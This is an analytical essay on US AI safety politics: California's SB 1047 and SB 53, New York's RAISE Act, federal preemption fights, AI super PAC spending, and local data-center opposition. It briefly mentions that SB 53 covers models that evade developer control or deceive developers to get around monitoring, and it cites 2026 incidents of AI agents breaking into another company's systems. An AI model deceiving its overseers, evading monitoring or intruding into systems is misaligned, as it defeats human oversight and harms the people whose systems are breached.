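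The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the 10^26 threshold, but its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the law's penalties do not apply to them.

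| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | The company chooses its own standards and must follow them |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Shutdown ability | Compulsory | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
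| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including officers, and contractors or unpaid advisers who work on critical harms | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

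A company can comply with SB 53 by writing a weak safety framework and following it. The largest penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. The law is mainly useful because it requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, so others can criticize them, and makes it illegal to misrepresent whether they are following those frameworks.

SB 53 also addresses loss of control, the danger that worries AI risk advocates most, more directly than SB 1047 did, though neither text mentions extinction. Its opening findings list "loss of control" among the possible catastrophes, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Under SB 53, companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's findings mentioned human control only in passing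 and named weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as the threats.

### Who fought SB 1047, and when

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and business groups opposed it within eight weeks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists nine trade associations against the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The bill had three sponsors; these were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Economic Security California Action, which worried about a few large companies controlling AI; and the youth organization Encode Justice. Most of the other 38 supporters were AI safety groups and small technology firms, though a regional ironworkers' council was the main exception.

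The April version of the bill was stricter than the one that later passed. It required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out dangerous abilities, and to certify their answer under penalty of perjury to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The trade associations called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model before training it. Committee staff pointed out that a developer who could not rule out the danger could still train the model if it took precautions. The associations' objection that some of the standards were vague was stronger, and the staff partly agreed with it. The associations also feared a patchwork of state rules, and noted that federal officials were already writing guidance under Biden's order.

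Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's premise, complaining of "imagined threats of machines run amok" with no basis in reality. The staff responded by citing the 2023 extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety had quoted in its letter of support, and endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The advocates had been more open about extinction when lobbying for the bill than in its text.

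Several AI companies wrote to Wiener about the bill in June and July, and national politicians did so in August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to him on 7 August that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills and had not expected this one to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On the same day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

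Wiener softened SB 1047 on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, describes the changes. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care," a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance." Wiener also removed a uniform pricing requirement after startups and large companies complained.

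These concessions partly won over Anthropic. The company had asked for amendments, and on 21 August it told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Other opponents hardly moved. In a letter of 19 August, members of Congress acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems," according to the House Science Committee Democrats. OpenAI (2024) declared its opposition on 21 August and asked for federal regulation. The next day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Google and Meta had already sent Wiener their concerns, as ThePrint reported.

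OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive away talent. Its position was a little awkward, since the licensing Sam Altman had suggested to the Senate would have been stricter than the bill. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). It's consistent to want a strict federal rule and no state rule, but in August 2024 a strict federal rule was unlikely. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but that getting one would be an uphill fight, according to the Los Angeles Times's *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

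The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. Some of its objections were exaggerated. It compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would misuse an engine, although the bill required reasonable care and excluded harms that a developer's model had not materially enabled. But the worry about liability was partly justified, because a company that lets the public download a model can't control what people do with it afterwards, and the bill could have held the company responsible for some of the results.

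The alert did not mention the sponsors or their donors, in contrast to Ted Cruz's attack on RAND the following month. It quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Pelosi and Lofgren were among the best-known opponents of SB 1047, so national politicians did not split neatly by party over it. The trade associations opposed the bill early and mostly on practical grounds, which supports the claim that companies would have fought a rule like this whoever proposed it. But the associations were acting after the publicity of 2023, so the case cannot show how they would have treated the same bill in a quieter year.

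### The veto and the expert report

The Assembly passed SB 1047 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed the bill, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he accepted more of the advocates' case than the trade associations had. He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did not act.

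He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because small specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

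SB 53 shares the first two faults. It has the same computing threshold, puts most of its duties on an even narrower group of companies, and applies regardless of where people use a model. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, but more likely he cared less about them than about how burdensome the resulting duties were. Buck Shlegeris thought the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 had probably persuaded Newsom. That is plausible, but the veto message is not enough to confirm it.

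On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized SB 1047, co-led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their final report appeared in June 2025, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes it at length.

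The experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more openness about companies' safety practices, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers, but they did not endorse any particular bill. They also said the evidence was unclear but growing for some severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The governor had chosen these experts himself, and they now gave cautious support to an argument that Chamber of Progress had dismissed as fiction in April 2024.

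### How SB 53 passed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was even narrower at first. The version the Senate passed in May 2025 would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The vote was 37 to 0, with Republicans in favour. The Assembly then added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which Wiener took from the experts' recommendations. It passed the new version by 45 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

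Opposition in the Senate appeared once SB 53 placed new duties on companies. The final Senate vote was almost the same as the one on SB 1047, although SB 53 was far weaker. Legislators had been ready to pass the stronger bill too, so the main question is why the governor signed SB 53.

Eight business associations formally opposed SB 53. Four of them, including the California Chamber and TechNet, had been among the nine that opposed SB 1047 in April 2024. Chamber of Progress also wrote against an earlier draft of SB 53, calling the idea of a model evading human control "highly abstract" and saying the paperwork would burden small companies and expose trade secrets. SB 53 had dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown ability and ban on dangerous releases, but this evidently did not satisfy these groups.

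Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research supported both bills. By September 2025, SB 53's supporters also included the state Democratic Party, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the University of California and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Comparing this list with SB 1047's from April 2024, which looks much narrower, is unfair because SB 1047 still had five months to gain supporters.

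### Why Newsom signed the second bill

SB 53 became law even though advocates still sponsored it openly, and most of them were the same people who had sponsored SB 1047. So in California, at least, their involvement did not ruin a bill's chances, and hiding it would probably have gained them little.

SB 53's lighter duties are the best-supported explanation for why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's guide, also describes the law as narrower than earlier proposals with a "kill switch" and outside audits. But the effect of the lighter duties can't be separated from that of the expert report, because Wiener based the bill on the report's recommendations. Newsom had asked for evidence, and the bill he received followed his own advisers' advice. If he wanted to sign a bill without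 admitting that the veto was a mistake, this one allowed him to.

The lighter duties also partly explain the companies' positions. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already started publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly turned an existing practice into an obligation. Anthropic, which had only leaned toward SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the signing. No AI lab is on the formal lists of supporters and opponents of either bill, but this is weak evidence of the labs' positions, since OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 long after the April list.

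The bills' publicity is harder to compare without counts of news stories about each. SB 1047 became a national fight, with letters from members of Congress and famous scientists. If SB 53 got less attention, that may have helped it pass, but it may also have got less attention because fewer powerful people objected. The two bills are therefore only weak evidence that advocates did better in 2025 because they were quieter.

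Federal policy had also changed. In 2024, the California Chamber cited Biden's executive order as proof that Washington was acting, and Newsom's veto message pointed to the work of the US AI Safety Institute. By September 2025, Trump had repealed the order and his officials had renamed the institute. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, especially without a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By then, industry groups were asking Congress to override state AI laws, which made it harder for them to argue that a federal rule was already on its way.

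Progress in AI between the two bills probably made catastrophic risk easier to take seriously, as the experts' remarks about growing evidence suggest. New York helps show how much difference this made, because its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, after the same year of progress. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then repealed that text and replaced it with wording close to SB 53.

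The rewritten RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in a few ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a state office and pay a share of its costs. But the act doesn't ban dangerous releases or require outside audits. New York's legislature, like California's, was willing to pass a strong bill, but the changes the governor asked for removed the ban, even after a year of better models. New York is not a fully independent test, because its negotiators could copy a signed California law, and companies had an obvious reason to ask for the same rules in both states.

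Advocates' choices seem to have affected how strong the opposition was, and whether it won, more than whether it existed. The established trade associations opposed every version that put real duties on companies, but Anthropic and Newsom became more favourable as the duties became lighter. This record does not fit very well with the strong version of the opposition claim, that opponents would have been equally hostile whatever advocates did. But advocates influenced the opposition through what they proposed, and they reduced it by giving up most of what SB 1047 would have achieved.

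### Did SB 1047 make things worse?

In the 2025 discussion with Shlegeris about speaking bluntly to politicians, Nate Soares put SB 1047's effect on the debate "somewhere between neutral and quite bad." He suggested that it might have helped turn the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance against what they saw as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He also thought it had led prominent Democrats, such as Newsom and Pelosi, to commit themselves against doing much.

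His deeper complaint was that the bill did not describe the looming threat of extinction its supporters feared, so a reader might conclude that annual safety reports were a fairly good answer to the problem. Soares would have written a bill that openly described a danger many scientists and industry leaders had warned about, with rules designed to prevent it. He remembered saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight.

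Shlegeris replied that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and would have had fewer supporters. He could not think of any opponents who would have supported the bill because it was stronger, and the companies and investors lobbying against it surely would not have. He also thought SB 1047 would have been good for reducing the risk of an AI takeover, even though it was far from everything he wanted. Soares answered that he had meant a bill that openly stated a different purpose, not the same bill with a few more restrictions.

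The charge about Cruz and Vance is weakly supported, and Soares made it tentatively. In July 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 became national news, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Cruz's letter that September was about the order and "censorship." Both men had reasons to dislike AI rules that were unrelated to the California bill. Newsom's later conduct also counts against Soares's argument, since a year after the veto Newsom signed a bill by the same senator on the same subject. Pelosi did commit herself in public, but she would hardly have liked a bill about extinction any better.

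Soares has a better case on the wording. A California State Senate press release about SB 1047 warned of cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and new biological weapons, all fairly respectable concerns. Even so, on the day the bill passed the Assembly, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) said it had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. The advocates faced much of the ridicule that comes with sounding strange, without getting to explain what worried them.

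SB 53 then named loss of control in its findings, and Newsom signed it. Frankness was less risky by then, because his own experts had already used the phrase and the bill's duties were light. Still, the signing suggests that Wiener could have been franker in 2024 without losing much, as long as he didn't also make SB 1047 stricter. Shlegeris was mainly defending SB 1047's moderate duties, and the evidence favours him there, because Newsom found even those too strict.

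## The federal fight over state AI laws and the industry's election spending

Business groups had to fight Scott Wiener's bills one at a time, and they faced similar fights in other states. They could avoid most of this if Congress stopped states from passing AI laws. A first attempt failed in the Senate in July 2025, and weeks later some of the industry's richest investors and executives began paying to elect friendlier politicians. These events are useful for testing the opposition claim because they show when companies and investors organized, what they were reacting to and whom they attacked.

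### When the opponents organized

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, by the Center for AI Policy, which wanted stricter rules, puts OpenAI's lobbying at $380,000 in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is probably too low, since OpenAI itself reported about $1.76 million. Larger companies spend far more, though not only on AI. Eight of the largest technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to cainhillier's *Capitol Hill Climbing*.

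These totals are a poor measure of opposition to safety rules. Universities and banks lobby on AI too, and some of them want subsidies. The filings also bundle subjects together. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, describes a filing from late 2024 in which Microsoft paid a Washington firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, privacy and government surveillance, with no breakdown by subject. But the filings show investors and trade groups lobbying consistently on copyright and export controls as well as safety. Preemption of state AI laws barely appeared in them before mid-2025.

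The investor Marc Andreessen gave the opposition much of its public language. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called the belief in AI risk a cult. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, argued that slowing AI would cause deaths and listed existential risk among the ideas its readers should oppose. In December his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support or oppose politicians based solely on their attitude to technology.

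| Date | Step against AI rules | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen's first essay | GPT-4 in March; Altman's suggestion of licences and the extinction statement in May |
| December 2023 | Horowitz's announcement | Biden's executive order in October; a political deal on the EU's AI law six days earlier |
| April 2024 | Nine trade associations oppose SB 1047 | Wiener introduced the bill in February |
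| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Colorado's AI law of 2024; hundreds of new state bills |
| August 2025 | Investors and executives launch the campaign group Leading the Future | The Senate removed the moratorium in July; New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June; OpenAI released GPT-5 that month |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Newsom signed SB 53 in September; Congress left preemption out of the annual defence bill |

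The essays came soon after the advocates' best-known warnings, while the expensive steps came after states had started passing laws. This order fits the idea that advocacy provoked an argument and legislation provoked the spending. But it's weak evidence, because AI companies also grew much richer in these years and had more to protect.

### Who defeated the moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that it applied to states that wanted a share of new federal broadband money. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

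The margin makes the moratorium look more unpopular among senators than it was, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The decisive senator was probably Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists, but she then decided the exceptions were too weak, abandoned the deal and led the amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat.

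Like Blackburn, 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected, as had 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators. Child-safety groups, unions and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon were also opposed. Most of these opponents wanted to protect children, workers, artists or the powers of their own states.

AI risk advocates belonged to this coalition but didn't lead it. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants more AI regulation, both campaigned against the clause, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in *The New York Times*. The advocates' organizing may have helped the other groups act in time. The argument closest to theirs came from the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the budget bill without noticing the clause and later said nobody knew what AI would be able to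 do in ten years. Governors and attorneys general defend their powers whether or not they worry about superintelligence, so the moratorium would probably have failed without the advocates.

### From an executive order to three bills

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the federal actions that followed. On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws counted as "onerous" lost access to some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission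 sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to cancel state laws. The pressure may still have had some effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he made AI money an issue in his state senate campaign and won.

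In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on 4 June 2026 that offered federal rules in return for a three-year freeze on state ones, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading labs twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected almost at once, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI.

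The two members offered a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have set national standards for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with lighter duties for smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not have added new duties for AI developers in those areas, but would have kept their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

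The coalition for state powers had changed by then. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies joined the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm in asking for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and the right of states to go further. The letter mentions "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and cites that summer's incidents with AI agents. The AI risk advocates had joined a coalition in 2025 that mostly cared about other things, and a year later some of its members endorsed the advocates' main argument.

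On 19 November Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act to set minimum federal standards while letting states keep or pass stricter rules. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Two more proposals appeared in early December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

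The proposals differ mainly in how much the government would do. Trahan's bill relies on independent organizations to verify safety and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent verifiers but would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties. The draft would also let officials require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

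None of the three is law, and Maloy is the only Republican who formally backs any of them. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Opponents of state AI laws have spent a year and a half seeking a federal statute to block those laws and still don't have one. The new bills don't preempt state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

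### What the election money bought

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they name their donors and don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started with about $100 million, including $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

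A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines." *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not be spent on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million of his own to Public First.

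Counts of AI groups' total election spending differ slightly. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI groups had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day, $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $72.3 million, including nearly $28 million from groups that want fewer AI rules. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) puts those groups' spending at just over $29 million.

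Groups that want fewer rules seem to have provided well under half of the direct spending on candidates. Most of the rest presumably came from groups that want more rules, although a few groups, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, are hard to classify. Leading the Future had far more money than it spent on congressional candidates, and it spent some of the remainder on state races and advertising about AI policy. Still, these races do not fit the common picture of a rich industry outspending a few worried researchers.

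| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: between $4.1 million and $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
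| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |

The New York figures are Stan's and total about $23 million, while Sledge's analysis of federal records gives $21.3 million. Most of the other figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The South Carolina range runs from White's lower count to the $4.8 million that Stan and Gil report.

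Bores was a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and AI groups spent more than a quarter of all their congressional election money on the contest over him. His defeat was a doubtful victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the network did not celebrate, and took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused the result.

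After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Earlier in the year, Leading the Future had paid about $372,000 for an advertisement promoting Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas House primary, as a "MAGA warrior." The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination.

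White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that high win rates mean little when a committee backs many candidates who were going to win anyway. Losses in close races don't mean much more, because Democrats had a strong year and won both chambers. Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost, including Marques, the candidate of the side that wants more regulation. The results show that AI money could not rescue a candidate from a bad year for their party, but they don't show that voters chose between positions on AI.

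### Business interest or provocation?

The opposition has two plausible explanations. Companies with a lot to lose may fight any costly rule, whoever proposes it. Or the advocates may have provoked the opposition, because talk of extinction, pauses and licences gave investors an enemy and a cause. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act fit both explanations, since each was costly and had the advocates' support, so rules that the advocates did not write are a better test.

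Colorado's law is the best example. It dealt with AI systems that discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and it came from legislators concerned with consumer protection and civil rights. It still drew industry opposition, two lawsuits and a proposed federal statement aimed at similar laws. Trump's December 2025 order also used it as the example of a harmful state law. The choice of a discrimination law suggests that advocates' warnings about superintelligence were not the main provocation.

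Child safety offers an even closer comparison. In 2025 the California legislature passed a popular bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors, sponsored by the children's group Common Sense Media. Technology trade groups lobbied hard against it, and Newsom vetoed it in October, two weeks after he signed the advocates' bill, SB 53. The chatbot bill was stricter than SB 53, so the veto doesn't prove that the industry hated it more.

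The pattern predates the advocates' campaigns. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block California's law on children's privacy and online safety in December 2022, more than three months before the pause letter. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and OpenAI used the same document to ask for relief from state AI laws.

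The cryptocurrency industry's election spending suggests that the AI industry didn't need provocation from people worried about extinction to form super PACs. Fairshake, crypto's main election network, spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly politicians and punish hostile ones, with Andreessen Horowitz among its largest funders. Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, copied the method. Crypto faced no campaign over extinction risk, yet crypto groups spent $170.5 million on congressional races in 2026, more than twice as much as all the AI groups together.

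But business interest does less to explain whom the opponents attacked. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported that one purpose of Leading the Future was to quash the debate over whether AI might overpower humanity. An ordinary trade lobby would have little reason to care about a philosophical debate. The network then aimed its biggest attack at a legislator who wrote a frontier safety law, rather than one who wrote a law about chatbots for children or discrimination in hiring.

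The cost of the RAISE Act alone hardly justifies the attack on Bores, since Leading the Future spent more than twice the law's top penalty of $3 million on its campaign against him. The group may have wanted to frighten other legislators, which is how Fairshake works and is consistent with business interest. It may also have disliked what Bores stood for. It probably had both motives. Attacking a children's advocate would have looked much worse than attacking Bores.

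The opposition would probably have formed at about the same time and with similar funding even if AI risk advocates had proposed nothing. States considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, most of them about subjects such as deepfakes, discrimination and children, and those bills gave companies enough reason to want preemption. But the opponents would have had less reason to call people "doomers" or accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, and Bores might have had an easier primary. This supports most of the strong version of the opposition claim, but not the part about hostility to advocates.

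### Changes of side in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most powerful AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Neither explanation predicted this. Business interest is a strained explanation, although a slowdown that binds every company equally hurts each one less than slowing down alone would, and it may protect the leading companies from new rivals. Provocation explains the call even less well, because advocates were demanding more than ever. The executives had just seen AI agents break into another company's systems, which is a simpler reason for changing their minds.

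Their support for slower development does not commit them to any particular law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step backwards, since it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. If he is right, even the company that finances the advocates' side behaves partly as the business explanation predicts.

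The Trump administration, which had attacked state rules as burdensome, also changed its approach. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also describe the administration's current practice as approval before release in all but name, although the June order on testing was voluntary. Holly Elmore, a campaigner, claims that the White House used export controls to cut off access to an Anthropic model, reportedly in June. That would fit this change, but her brief mention deserves little weight because it can't establish how far any such action went or why officials took it.

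In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By early December he and Brockman had published a call for standards to keep people "in control of the future." Leading the Future, which Brockman helped fund, still had just over $20 million after the election. How the group uses that money will be better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want than any statement they sign.

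## Local opposition to data centers

Residents of hundreds of American communities have fought data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, among many other uses. More than 4,000 data centers operate in the United States, and companies are planning or building 3,000 more, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026). The campaign against them is probably the largest popular movement connected with AI so far, and AI risk advocates had little to do with it.

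### How small the advocates' part was

The timing is the best evidence that local opposition did not start with the AI safety field. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, tracks this opposition nationwide. Its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years to early 2025 and found 142 activist groups in 24 states, motivated largely by local concerns. Fortune (2026) reports 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026. Humans First, the main group opposing data centers with roots in the AI safety field, launched only that month.

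Most of the organizers come from older causes. Route Fifty's *Meet the women leading the people-powered push against data centers* (2026) profiles an urban planner and Abre' Conner, who runs environmental justice work at the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The Climate Emergency Fund's *AI Data Centers* describes a plan to raise $4.5 million for such campaigns in 2026. Critics looking for hidden donors also found environmental groups. The Daily Wire's *Left wing foreign billionaires fund groups trying to cripple AI infrastructure* names 350.org and the Sierra Club, among others. The article is partisan, but its sources had good reason to mention AI safety donors if they could.

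Humans First is the clearest exception. The Center for AI Safety incubated it and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It began as a nonpartisan group but became a conservative one in April 2026, led by Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who had helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. It then turned to data centers and held a national day of protest on 18 July. Techstrong IT reported that some rallies drew only a dozen people and others several dozen. The group complains of backroom deals and nondisclosure agreements in its material on data centers, and it opposes a national moratorium.

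The other possible exception is Senator Bernie Sanders. Yudkowsky and Soares met him at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer, and in March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. The meeting may have affected his reasons for the bill. But the environmental group Food & Water Watch and about 230 other organizations had already called for a national moratorium in December 2025, according to the Michigan radio station WHMI, which was describing a report hostile to them.

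### What residents object to, and how they stop a project

Electricity bills are the most common complaint. A large data center may need new power lines and generating plants, and if the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. Residents also worry about water for cooling, constant noise, falling property values and the loss of open land. People near one site in Virginia described fumes and gas turbines to reporters (The Star, *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres*, 2026). Tax breaks add to the resentment. The AI Now Institute, which criticizes the AI industry mostly over present harms, says the equipment is so expensive that exempting it from property tax is a very large subsidy.

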